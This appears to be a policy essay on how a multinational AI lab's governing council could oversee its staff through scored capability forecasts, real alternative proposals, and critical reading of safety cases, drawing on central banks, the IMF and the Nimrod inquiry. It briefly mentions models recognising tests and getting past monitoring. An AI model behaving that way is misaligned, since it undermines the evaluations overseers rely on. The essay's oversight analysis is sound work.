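When war in the Middle East drove up energy prices, the Bank of England went further and in April published three scenarios in place of a single forecast, according to investingLive (2026). The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November returns to a central projection, with two scenarios beside it. In one, energy prices rise sharply again and wages follow. In the other, households and firms cut back so much that wages do not respond. Staff also simulated how interest rates might have to move in each case. The committee voted 8–1 to raise its rate to 4%. The scenarios give outsiders some idea of what would change its mind.

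The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) is probably the most useful precedent for a lab. Bank staff compared a decade of the Bank's forecasts with those of outside forecasters and simple models, using only the data available when the Bank made each forecast. Overall, none of the alternatives would have done better. But for unemployment up to a year ahead, a model based only on past unemployment was more accurate than the Bank's forecasts, partly because the government kept extending its pandemic job scheme. The Bank had also overpredicted unemployment since 2015.

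The staff then separated errors caused by unforeseeable events from errors in their own understanding. Inflation peaked in late 2022 more than eight percentage points above the mid-2021 forecasts. Energy prices explained about half of that gap, and other global factors most of the rest. These factors could not fully explain why inflation then stayed high for so long, so the staff concluded that their models of wages and prices needed work.

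Bernanke left open whether the Bank's staff should own the forecast, as Aikman and Barwell (2026) report in a summary of outside reactions to his review. Members who help to make a forecast probably understand it better. In the example lab, however, the staff should own the forecast. If nine delegates bargain over a number, nobody can tell afterwards who was responsible for any error, so the council can't learn how reliable its staff's forecasts are.

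### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

A lab's staff have to forecast what the next model will be able to do, how soon, and with what risk. They can predict pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, quite well by extending the trend from smaller models. Shortly after OpenAI began training GPT-4, it accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But staff can't tell from the loss whether a model can correct a laboratory procedure.

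The public record mostly concerns the speed of AI progress in general. In April 2025, a group now called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 came at about 65% of the predicted pace. It also gives a figure of 75%, from averaging over individual predictions instead of categories, though the group considers that the worse measure.

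The group's forecasts then moved the other way, toward earlier dates. One of its milestones is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on *AI 2027*, says this was partly because the length of the tasks that AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and because a new Claude model had impressed Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project changed its dates only slightly in August.

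On 10 November 2026, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* sharply shortened its forecasts. All the authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development by a lot. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research.

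Nobody can tell yet whether these dates are right, and good forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes. But a council that had planned its safety work around the August dates would have had to start again in November. Staff forecasts should therefore have an expiry date. In the example lab, the staff could renew them before every run, and sooner if a model clearly outperforms their expectations.

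Another long record shows why counting hits is not enough. The State of AI Report (2026), which an investor publishes every year, has graded 59 of its predictions from 2018 to 2024 and counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses, a hit rate of 53% counting partial hits as misses. Most of the predictions were about unlikely events, and anyone who predicted that nothing unusual would happen could have scored higher without telling readers anything useful. To judge such a record fairly, one needs to know how likely the forecaster thought each event was.

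### Scoring forecasts that come as probabilities

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose the example lab completes 20 runs in five years. Its staff forecast a 5% chance of a dangerous capability appearing in each run, and it appears in four. Each of the 16 runs without it scores 0.05², or 0.0025, and each of the four with it scores 0.95², or 0.9025. The mean is 0.1825. Someone who had forecast 20% every time would have scored 0.16.

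| Forecast | Mean Brier score over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| 0% every time | 0.2 |
| 5% every time (the staff) | 0.1825 |
| 20% every time | 0.16 |
| 50% for six runs, including the four with the capability, and 5% for the other 14 | 0.077 |

Bad luck is unlikely to explain the staff's error. If the 5% forecast had been right and the runs were independent, the capability would have appeared in four or more of the runs only about 1.6% of the time. The council could not have been nearly so sure after the first year, because even with a correct forecast of 5%, there is a 19% chance that the capability appears at least once in four runs.

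The comparison with 20% is a little unfair, because nobody knew that rate in advance. Outsiders who had said 15% before each run would have scored 0.1625, and beating the staff with a forecast made in advance would be meaningful. A constant 20% also doesn't help the council choose which run to stop. The forecaster in the last row does much better by picking out the riskier runs, even though two of the six turned out harmless.

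The Brier score gives staff who care about it a reason to be honest. If they believe the chance is 20% but write 5%, their expected score worsens from 0.16 to 0.1825. They may care more about getting the run approved, though, and the council will only see the score much later. Publishing the record before every vote would help, because staff with a history of estimating too low would find it harder to get their next estimate accepted.

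The score is nearly useless for very rare disasters. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% and the staff say 0.1%, their estimate is ten times too low, but this worsens their score by only 0.00008 on average. No lab will carry out enough runs to detect that. The council should instead ask for forecasts of less rare events that could lead to a disaster, such as a model getting past its monitoring or outsiders defeating the safeguards within a week. Good scores on these are some reason, though not proof, to trust the staff's judgement about rarer events.

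### A forecasting routine for the example lab

Three weeks before each run, the council's secretariat could send the staff ten questions, each with a date and a test that will settle it, for example "Will the model answer at least 50% of the laboratory questions correctly by the end of post-training?" The staff would give a probability for each answer, which nobody could change later. Four runs a year would yield 40 scored forecasts a year, enough to give a rough picture of the staff's accuracy after a year or two. Forecasts for the same run tend to be wrong together, so 40 of them carry less information than 40 independent forecasts would.

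The sheet should also specify the assumptions behind each forecast. A 5% chance that the model will give dangerous help means little unless readers know whether the safeguards are on and how many attempts the model gets. Unlike the Bank of England's committee, the council can choose these conditions, and it should ask for at least one forecast with the safeguards off. If the staff later use twice the planned computing power, the evaluators can note that the assumption failed and judge the forecasting method separately.

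At least three outside forecasters should answer the same questions on the same day, before they see the staff's figures. They can sign a confidentiality agreement and read the same summary of the planned run. The secretariat then averages their answers, since individual forecasters rarely beat the average for long. It could recruit people with good records in public exercises such as AI Digest's yearly survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares that survey's forecasts with what happened. Outsiders will know less about the lab's methods than its staff do, but they are not seeking approval for a run. Their answers can serve as the separate risk estimate that the first review requires.

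After the run, the auditors should determine the outcomes, because staff who run the tests could make their own forecasts come true by testing less rigorously. The evaluation office calculates the scores and looks for errors that are consistently in one direction. After a few years, it could repeat the Romers' calculation to find out how much weight the outside forecasts deserve alongside the staff's. Once a year, the staff should also build their forecast from scratch instead of adjusting the last one, in case it carried forward an old mistake.

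Two problems complicate the scoring. Once one model has a dangerous capability, most later ones will have it too, so forecasting questions about it soon become too easy. The secretariat then has to ask harder ones, such as whether a model can do the same with cheaper equipment. The council may also refuse the runs that staff consider most dangerous. The record will then cover only runs that looked safe enough to approve, and nobody will find out whether the forecasts about the others were right.

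The delegates should choose two scenarios to accompany the central forecast on each sheet, as Bernanke recommends for the Bank's committee. For one run, they might ask what happens if the model reaches the danger limit before the half-way review, or if the tests miss half of what it can do. For each scenario, the staff would describe the earliest sign that it was coming true and how long the lab would then have to respond. A delegate who can't judge whether 5% is the right number can still see that a warning two days before deployment would come too late.

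## Getting real alternatives before the council

An accurate forecast is of limited use to delegates who have only one plan to vote on. If the staff write a single proposal for each training run, they have made most of the decision before the council meets, even if every figure in the proposal is right.

### Why a council that wants 30 approves 60

In a simple example, training runs are sized from 0 to 100, where a run of 100 would occupy all the lab's processors for three months. The council wants a run of 30 and judges any other size by how far it is from 30. The staff want 80. The staff write the proposal, and the council can only accept or refuse it.

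The council wants a run of 30. If refusing the staff's proposal means no run at all, the council will accept anything up to 60, since 60 is no further from 30 than 0 is, and the staff propose 60. If refusing means a run of 20, which is only 10 away from what the council wants, the staff can get no more than 40.

| Run size if the council refuses | Run size the staff can get | Distance from what the council wants |
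|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 20 |

The fallback therefore matters as much as the proposal. A fallback can also be too generous. In the last row, the council would like to go down to 30, but the staff have no reason to propose anything below 50.

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked this out for voters who approve budgets in referendums. The official who proposes the budget may be sincere, like a school superintendent who believes that more schooling is good for the town. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition.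 Lab staff who neglected an ageing model would likewise find it easier to get a large training run approved.

Romer and Rosenthal also warned politicians that trying to control spending by making every programme's budget start again from zero could backfire. If most legislators are unwilling to lose a programme, the threat of no funding helps the agency get more money.

Oregon later provided a test. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its budget was often left with little or no money. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* found that between 1981 and 1986 large districts used the implicit threat of closing schools to get more than voters wanted to spend. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose budget was rejected kept at least the previous year's budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this change sharply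 limited districts' ability to win large budgets by threat. This is good evidence because the rule changed while the districts still wrote the proposals. It may understate the problem at a lab, because parents know what a closed school means, while delegates rely on the staff to tell them how bad a refusal would be.

The two-thirds rule in the example lab gives some protection. Suppose the nine governments want runs of 10, 15, 20 and so on up to 50, and rejecting the staff's proposal means a run of 0. Each government will then accept up to twice the size it wants. Five would accept 60, but the rule requires six votes, and the sixth has to come from the government that wants 25, so the staff can get at most 50.

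### When the staff can keep proposing

A better fallback helps less if a decision has many parts and the staff can keep making new proposals. Suppose the council divides 100 units of computing time. Each government's researchers start with 10 units, and the lab's staff have the remaining 10 for their projects.

| | Governments A, B, C (each) | Governments D, E, F (each) | Governments G, H, I (each) | Lab staff |
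|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After the first vote | 11 | 11 | 0 | 34 |
| After the second | 12 | 0 | 1 | 61 |
| After the third | 0 | 1 | 2 | 91 |

Each proposal makes six governments slightly better off than they were the day before, so it passes. Delegates may not be able to prevent this by thinking ahead. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models sophisticated voters and a proposer who cannot make binding promises about later proposals. It proves that the proposer still gets their favourite outcome from any starting point. The result covers problems of dividing something up, as here. The council's best protection is to limit how often the staff can reopen a question and to let other people make proposals too.

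### Menus that staff draft

The staff of the US Federal Reserve have long written policy options for its rate-setting committee, the FOMC, in a document formerly called the Bluebook and now called Tealbook B. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2023) draws on the transcripts of 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990. The Bluebook typically contained three options. Participants often named one of them, but some wanted a mixture or something else. On average, about 18% preferred an interest rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the one the committee chose.

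No one seems to have published a count of how often the final decision fell outside the staff's options, but the December 2008 meeting shows how members could use them. The staff drafted four statements, which ranged from setting no specific target for the interest rate to leaving it at 1%. The committee adopted the range of 0 to 0.25% from the draft that the staff thought most likely. *Reputation for Confidence*, by Gáti and Handlan, compares the texts and shows that the committee took other passages from a second draft and added some wording that was in none of the four.

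When staff leave out alternatives, they may also be following the committee. In December 2019, all three options in the Federal Reserve's *Report to the FOMC on Economic Conditions and Monetary Policy* (2019) left the interest rate unchanged. The staff explained that the committee had already signalled that a change was unlikely. In June, the staff had included a cut. The committee's members had largely ruled out the alternatives themselves, but an outsider who saw only the December options might conclude that the staff had done so.

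The same doubt applies to the chair, who puts a proposal to the vote. Howes and colleagues find that the committee's decision moves almost one for one with the chair's stated preference, and that members who dissent have less influence at later meetings. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020), in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, accept that the chair's proposal always passes but argue that the chair designs it to pass. In their model, a member whose views fall in the middle sometimes gets to make a counter-proposal, so the chair has to propose something that member would accept. The model fits the data from 1974 to 2008 better than one in which the chair dictates the decision.

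Advisers can present three options of which only one is workable. In autumn 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, gave President Obama options of roughly 10,000, 40,000 and 85,000 extra troops and favoured 40,000. The army could hardly have supplied 85,000, and the generals thought 10,000 too few for the strategy. According to the journalist Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), Obama complained that he had been given only one real option. General James Cartwright, the second most senior US officer, had helped develop a plan for 20,000, but Woodward reports that Cartwright's superior, Admiral Mike Mullen, did not want to send it to the White House. Obama eventually sent 30,000 and announced that withdrawals would begin in July 2011.

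Robert Gates, then the defence secretary, later denied that the officers had plotted to force the president's hand. They may have believed that no smaller number would work. Obama had also approved an ambitious strategy that March, so the officers could reasonably say they were working out what his goals required. The dispute is hard to settle because a sincere expert and a manipulative one could have presented the same three numbers.

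### Proposals that arrive already negotiated

IMF staff negotiate a lending programme with the borrowing government before the Executive Board votes on it. The board almost never refuses, although there seems to be no public count of refusals. By the time of the vote, refusal would leave a country in crisis without a loan it was expecting, which is a very bad alternative to approval.

The IMF has rules meant to involve the board sooner when a loan is exceptionally large. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office searched the board's electronic calendar for these consultations and found extra meetings during the negotiations in only about 20% of cases. Management must also consult the board before it concludes the talks, but the office found such meetings in less than a third of cases. They typically took place on the day of the public announcement, which left directors no time to ask their governments.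 The calendar may miss private conversations, so these figures could be somewhat too low.

In May 2010 the IMF's board approved a loan of about €30 billion to Greece. Several directors asked why the plan did not make private lenders accept losses on Greek debt, but the board was not given that option to consider. Greece imposed such losses two years later. Influential European governments had opposed the idea in 2010, so its absence from the plan does not prove that the staff were imposing their own preference.

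Research on the IMF suggests that the staff and the board influence each other. Chwieroth, in *The Silent Revolution*, argues that the staff have informal power over lending and use it to favour borrowers whose officials share their outlook. But Angin and Breen, in *Guardians of the Balance Sheet*, found in four decades of transcripts that directors speak less positively about large loans when the IMF's own funds are tight. Staff who know this can shrink a loan before the board sees it. A lack of refusals therefore doesn't show whether the staff control the board or take care to obey it.

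Officials sometimes shape the institution itself. In *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012), the political scientists Tana Johnson and Johannes Urpelainen examined 180 randomly chosen international bodies. Governments alone created about 65 of them. Officials from existing organisations provided support in about 80 cases and contributed to the design in about 35. The last figure is probably too low, because Johnson and Urpelainen counted unclear cases as support.

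Governments may give this freedom even to officials they disagree with. In 1993 donor countries wanted to merge the AIDS programmes of six international agencies, all of which objected. The donors threatened to cut funding but needed the agencies' knowledge and local contacts, so they let the agencies design the new body, UNAIDS. The agencies gave themselves permanent seats on its board, while governments rotate through 22 seats. The United States was more successful in restraining UN officials who planned an environmental programme for the Caribbean in the early 1980s. It cut their funding, and the final agreement lacked the specific targets they had wanted. The officials kept working on the programme anyway because they were eager for it to exist.

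The founders of a joint lab will need AI researchers to help write its rules. But the founders themselves should at least decide who may make proposals and what happens if the council rejects one.

### What it costs to get better options

The simplest remedy is a rule that fixes in advance what happens if the council refuses a proposal, and requires the staff to state this fallback at the top of each one. If a refusal would leave 25 million processor-hours unused, worth €50 million at €2 an hour, delegates would feel pressure to approve almost anything. A refusal would waste much less if the processors passed automatically to a list of smaller projects. But a generous fallback lets the staff do more without permission. If the council refuses a run because it is dangerous, the dangerous work still has to stop, and only the safe projects on the list should go ahead.

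The council should also see a "do less" option and a "do later" option, each written by someone who favors it. An engineer assigned to write up a plan they dislike can do it carelessly, and delegates may not notice. Among 1,500 staff, someone usually prefers a smaller or later run. These advocates may exaggerate, and their proposals will give the delegates more to read. Governments that cannot agree may keep choosing "do later", so that option should name a start date and the new information the lab will have by then.

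Delegates need to hear about a plan before the lab has spent much on it. If a training run would cost €30 million and be worth €25 million to the governments, delegates should refuse it. But if the staff have already spent €10 million of that on data and contracts, finishing costs only another €20 million, and approval becomes the sensible choice.

A less obvious drawback of early consultation is that the staff can learn how large a run the council would accept. Suppose they think the limit is equally likely to be 40 or 60. If they propose 60 and a refusal means 0, they get 30 on average, so they do better by proposing 40. If a delegate tells them that the limit is 60, they will propose 60. Delegates should therefore use early meetings to discuss what the run is for and which alternatives the staff should work out, without revealing the largest size they would accept.

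Any member should have the right to commission another option. As with the counter-proposals in Riboni and Ruge-Murcia's model, the staff would then have to offer something better than the alternative a dissatisfied government could put forward. If that government has no experts of its own, the council's secretariat should write the option. Each government could commission at most two a year, to keep the number manageable. Some governments would use the right to win computing time for their own industries, but the other delegates could vote those options down.

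More options can also make it harder to decide. Romer and Rosenthal note that voting always produces a decision when one person controls the agenda, while open competition between proposals may leave no stable winner. The council therefore needs a voting order that nobody can change on the day of the vote.

Finally, the staff should record each option they drop, who dropped it and why. This is the most direct way to find out whether staff are steering the council or anticipating what it wants. But the record could make people more guarded. Howes and colleagues stop their study at 1990 partly because the Federal Reserve's 1993 decision to publish its transcripts made participants less willing to dissent. The lab could limit this effect by showing the record only to the council and its evaluation office for the first five years.

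### One training run with real alternatives

Suppose the example lab's staff want a run of 80, or 20 million processor-hours. If refusal meant no run, they would propose 60 and the council would approve it. But the founding governments have set the fallback at 20, or 5 million processor-hours. At the rate for EFAI's processors, that is about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, below the notification threshold of 10²⁵. The staff therefore expect the council to refuse anything above 40.

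Ten weeks before the planned start, the staff send the delegates one page on what the run is meant to achieve, without specifying its size. The delegates discuss it, and the secretariat finds authors for the alternatives. Any government that wants another option has two weeks to ask for it, but in this case none does. Thirty days before the start, all nine governments receive the options, each at most three pages long.

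| Option | Who writes it | Computing cost | Reason to choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run of 40 now | Head of training | €20 million | The most capable model soonest | The best test for dangerous biological abilities is not ready |
| A run of 30 now | An engineer who works on efficient training | €15 million | It may answer the same research question for less | The model may fall behind those of other labs |
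| A run of 40 in ten weeks | An evaluator who wants the better test first | €20 million | Staff can use the new test from the start | The lab loses ten weeks, and the test may be late |
| Refusal | The founding rules fix it | Up to €10 million | The lab can continue smaller projects | No large model this quarter |

At the meeting, delegates vote on the three proposals two at a time, by simple majority. They then hold a final vote between the winner and refusal, in which the winner needs six votes to pass. If each proposal loses to one of the others, the one with the smallest run goes to the final vote.

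If the council judged by size alone, it would choose a run of 30. The better fallback alone cuts the run from 60 to 40, and the "do less" option cuts it to 30, which saves €15 million compared with the original outcome. The head of training may still persuade the delegates that 30 is too small to answer the research question. They would then approve 40 after comparing it with a serious smaller plan, which they could not do when the only alternative was nothing.

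If two people spend two weeks writing each of the two alternatives, four runs a year require 32 weeks of work, less than one full-time job. Finding authors may be harder, because an engineer who argues against the head of training must keep working at the lab. The secretariat should choose the authors, and the head of training should have no say in their next promotion.

The record for this run lists two dropped options. The head of training dropped the run of 80 because the council would have refused it, which shows the staff adapting to the council. The director dropped a plan to improve last quarter's model instead of training a new one, and gave "not ambitious enough" as the reason. That was a choice about the lab's goals that the delegates might have wanted to make themselves, and they can now ask for that option before the next run.

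## Reading a safety case without being able to check the science

After a training run, the council must decide whether the model is safe enough to use, and the staff will send the council a paper arguing that it is. In several industries, such papers take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Delegates can't repeat the experiments behind a safety case, but they can check whether its conclusion follows from the results.

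Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Offshore oil companies there have had to write them since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people. Britain's nuclear inspectors look for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). A reader can look for five parts:

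- the top claim, which is what the staff want the council to believe
- the sub-claims, smaller statements that together would make the top claim true
- the argument, which is the reason why they would
- the evidence, such as test results, records and expert judgement
- the conditions of use, outside which the case does not apply

### From the claim down to the tests

Suppose the example lab's staff want to release a model and claim that it cannot give meaningful help with a biological weapon. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this an inability argument, because the model supposedly lacks the ability to cause the harm. The claim is too vague to test as stated, so delegates can ask whom the model might help and what that help is being compared with.

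A better top claim would be that a person with basic biology training who uses the model gets no further towards a known biological weapon than a similar person with a search engine and textbooks. The conditions might be that the lab keeps the weights, that users cannot connect the model to laboratory equipment, and that the case expires after six months.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Staff's confidence |
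|---|---|---|
| Staff have identified every step at which beginners usually fail | Interviews with 12 specialists | 90% |
| The model cannot get a beginner past any of those steps | A set of 200 questions and a trial with 60 students | 80% |
| The tests brought out the best the model can do | A second team's attempts with better tools | 70% |
| The public will get the version that staff tested | Auditors' comparison of the stored copies | 99% |

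The argument is that if the model cannot help someone with any of the difficult steps, it gives them no help that matters. The argument works only if all four sub-claims hold.

A delegate can trace the second row back to the tests. The model answered 60 of the 200 questions correctly, or 30%, while specialists averaged 65%. The staff reason that a model so far behind the specialists cannot coach a beginner. But the 60 correct answers might include almost every question about the one step where most beginners fail, and the average would not show this. A delegate can ask for the results for each step without knowing any biology.

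In the trial, 12 of 30 students succeeded at harmless practice tasks with the model, and 9 of 30 succeeded without it. The staff report "no statistically significant difference". But with groups this small, the result is compatible with anything from the model making students somewhat worse to it doubling their success rate. The delegate should ask how large an effect the trial could have missed.

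Any reassuring result is also worth less because models sometimes recognise tests.

Sometimes a safety case has no argument connecting its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for using test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no explanation of why those results are enough.

The claim in this example can no longer be made for the strongest models. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For those weapons the company has to rely on safeguards, and it now claims inability only for novel weapons.

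Anthropic has also changed what that claim means. Its threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic says its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, but a council should always compare the wording of a top claim with the wording in the previous safety case.

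### How confidence shrinks

Suppose a safety case has ten independent sub-claims that must all hold, and the staff are 95% sure of each. The chance that all ten hold is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A delegate who has read ten nearly convincing pages may well come away 95% sure of the whole case. To justify that confidence, the staff would have to be about 99.5% sure of each sub-claim.

Sub-claims are rarely independent in practice. Suppose a case needs ten of them to hold, and each has a 95% chance of holding. If they can fail only together, because of one mistake such as a badly chosen set of questions, the chance that all ten hold is 95%. If no two can fail together, it is 50%. Sometimes only one of several claims needs to hold. If either of two safeguards is enough, and each fails 5% of the time independently of the other, both fail only 0.25% of the time. So the delegates need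 to know whether the case requires every claim to hold or only one.

A figure of 60% means there is a 40% chance that at least one part of the argument is wrong. This isn't the same as a 40% chance of disaster, because the model may be harmless even if the argument is flawed.

In the example, the staff's four figures multiply to about 50%. Raising the weakest from 70% to 90% would increase the product to 64%, while raising the strongest to 100% would add less than one percentage point. Another two weeks of trying to bring out the model's best performance would therefore be much more useful than another audit of the stored copies.

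The total deserves little trust. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence in such arguments gives trustworthy results when engineers use it. The staff's 70% is also a judgement. The multiplication is useful mainly for finding the weak claim and for explaining to a minister why an argument made up of likely claims can have a doubtful conclusion.

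### Safety cases and risk reports in 2025 and 2026

Buhl, Sett and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), proposed that AI companies write safety cases for use in their own decisions and by their regulators. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) planned a series of safety case sketches for models more advanced than any that existed at the time, focusing on autonomy and loss of control. Its researchers have since published templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. A template can help staff organise their reasoning, but it is not evidence that any particular model is safe.

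Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, object that most work on AI safety cases starts too late. An aircraft engine is safe because its engineers made careful decisions from the start of the design, and tests are only one part of the case for it. In much of the AI work, the case for a finished model's safety is that testers found nothing wrong with it.

Nuclear inspectors expect the first version of a safety case at the design stage, when it consists mostly of intentions and claims, and expect evidence to replace the intentions later. The example lab could likewise write a first version before each training run. Delegates could then see at every later review which of the promised evidence had arrived.

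Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office a model report before they put a model on the market. The report describes how they identified, analysed and reduced the most serious risks, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code also asks them to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and to name foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This comes close to a safety case. But signing is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes.

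Anthropic has gone further than most in publishing its reasoning. Its first Risk Report, from February 2026, runs to more than 100 pages. One section argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the evaluators at METR, traced this conclusion mainly to a survey of 16 employees.

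In the survey, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. Five employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

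METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence did not establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A council that votes before release won't have that record of public use, so it needs a stronger safety case than the one METR reviewed. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, although Anthropic did not ask for any redactions.

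The critique of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 agrees that the model probably cannot replace the experts needed for a novel weapon. But it points out that Anthropic's judgement may have depended on fewer than ten specialists, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. It also estimates that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic has not disclosed any outside assessment of this part of its case.

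In both reviews, the reviewers asked whether the evidence could support the claim, and did not have to show that the model was dangerous. A patient delegate could have asked about the number of people surveyed or the lowest answer on the form.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a very hot pipe. The layout that made this possible was decades old. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

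*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod aircraft. Nearly everybody involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and did not tell its customer, the Ministry of Defence, how many there were. The ministry's team later rated that hazard "tolerable". Haddon-Cave also found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

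He described the handover in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Officials signed off the case during a slide presentation on a warm afternoon. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew the document existed.

A minister could have discovered some of this without knowing any engineering. By asking how many hazards were still open, and insisting on a number, the minister would have learned that the case was unfinished. The assumption that the aircraft was safe was harder to spot, because 30 years of flying sounds like evidence that it was safe. A lab's staff could make the same mistake by arguing that a new model is safe because the last six caused no trouble.

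Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted to keep them, but as short "risk cases" that the operators help to write. The statement *Nimrod Review* (2009) records that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The new name did not last, and the British military still writes safety cases.

### Whether the format invites confirmation

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the format is part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who have to write such an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it and stop when they have enough. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among her main criticisms and notes that those criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. Hobbs, in *Confirmation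 Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop the British offshore rules, replies in *Review of Leveson Paper* that she gives no source for this and that North Sea data do not support it. He accepts the point about confirmation bias, but says a capable regulator can counter it by rigorously challenging each case, and that Britain and Australia have such regulators. He also cites a review in which some companies said that writing a safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations so systematically.

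Wilkinson has an interest in defending a system he helped build, but he seems to be right about the accident rates. Those rates don't prove that safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases* (2020), are sympathetic to the method but call the evidence for its value poor. Major accidents are rare, and it is hard to separate the effect of a safety case from everything else a company does. Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as that engineers only ever write the case at the end, but they take confirmation bias seriously.

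A council can reduce the bias by changing what it asks for. In a 2014 discussion among safety engineers, Squair suggested turning the case into an argument for why the system is unsafe. The example lab's staff could begin each case with two pages on the most likely ways the model could help somebody build a weapon, and only then explain why they think it will not. People who want a release may still write those pages weakly, so a rival expert should also be able to write a version.

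### What readers make of "unlikely"

Even an honest and complete case can mislead through its wording. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, assigns defined probabilities to certain terms, such as "very likely" for at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand these terms as the IPCC intends.

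In a 2009 experiment described by DeSmog, 223 volunteers read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each one conveyed. They tended to read the words as less extreme than the IPCC meant. Budescu, Por and colleagues then ran a larger study in 24 countries and 17 languages, published as *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Only 27% of the people who read the words alone understood them as intended, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. Among people who also saw the numbers, 40% did. Most readers took high probabilities to be lower than the IPCC meant, and low ones to be higher.

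Budescu suspected that people let their own opinion of the event influence their reading. If so, a delegate who fears AI and one who is excited about it may read the same "unlikely" differently. The participants were members of the public, so delegates who read such papers every month may do better. But the nine governments in the example lab may also work in several languages.

The probability people read into a phrase also depends on the event it describes. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* cites research showing that people take a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid. They could likewise read different probabilities into a "slight chance" of a software fault and a "slight chance" of an epidemic.

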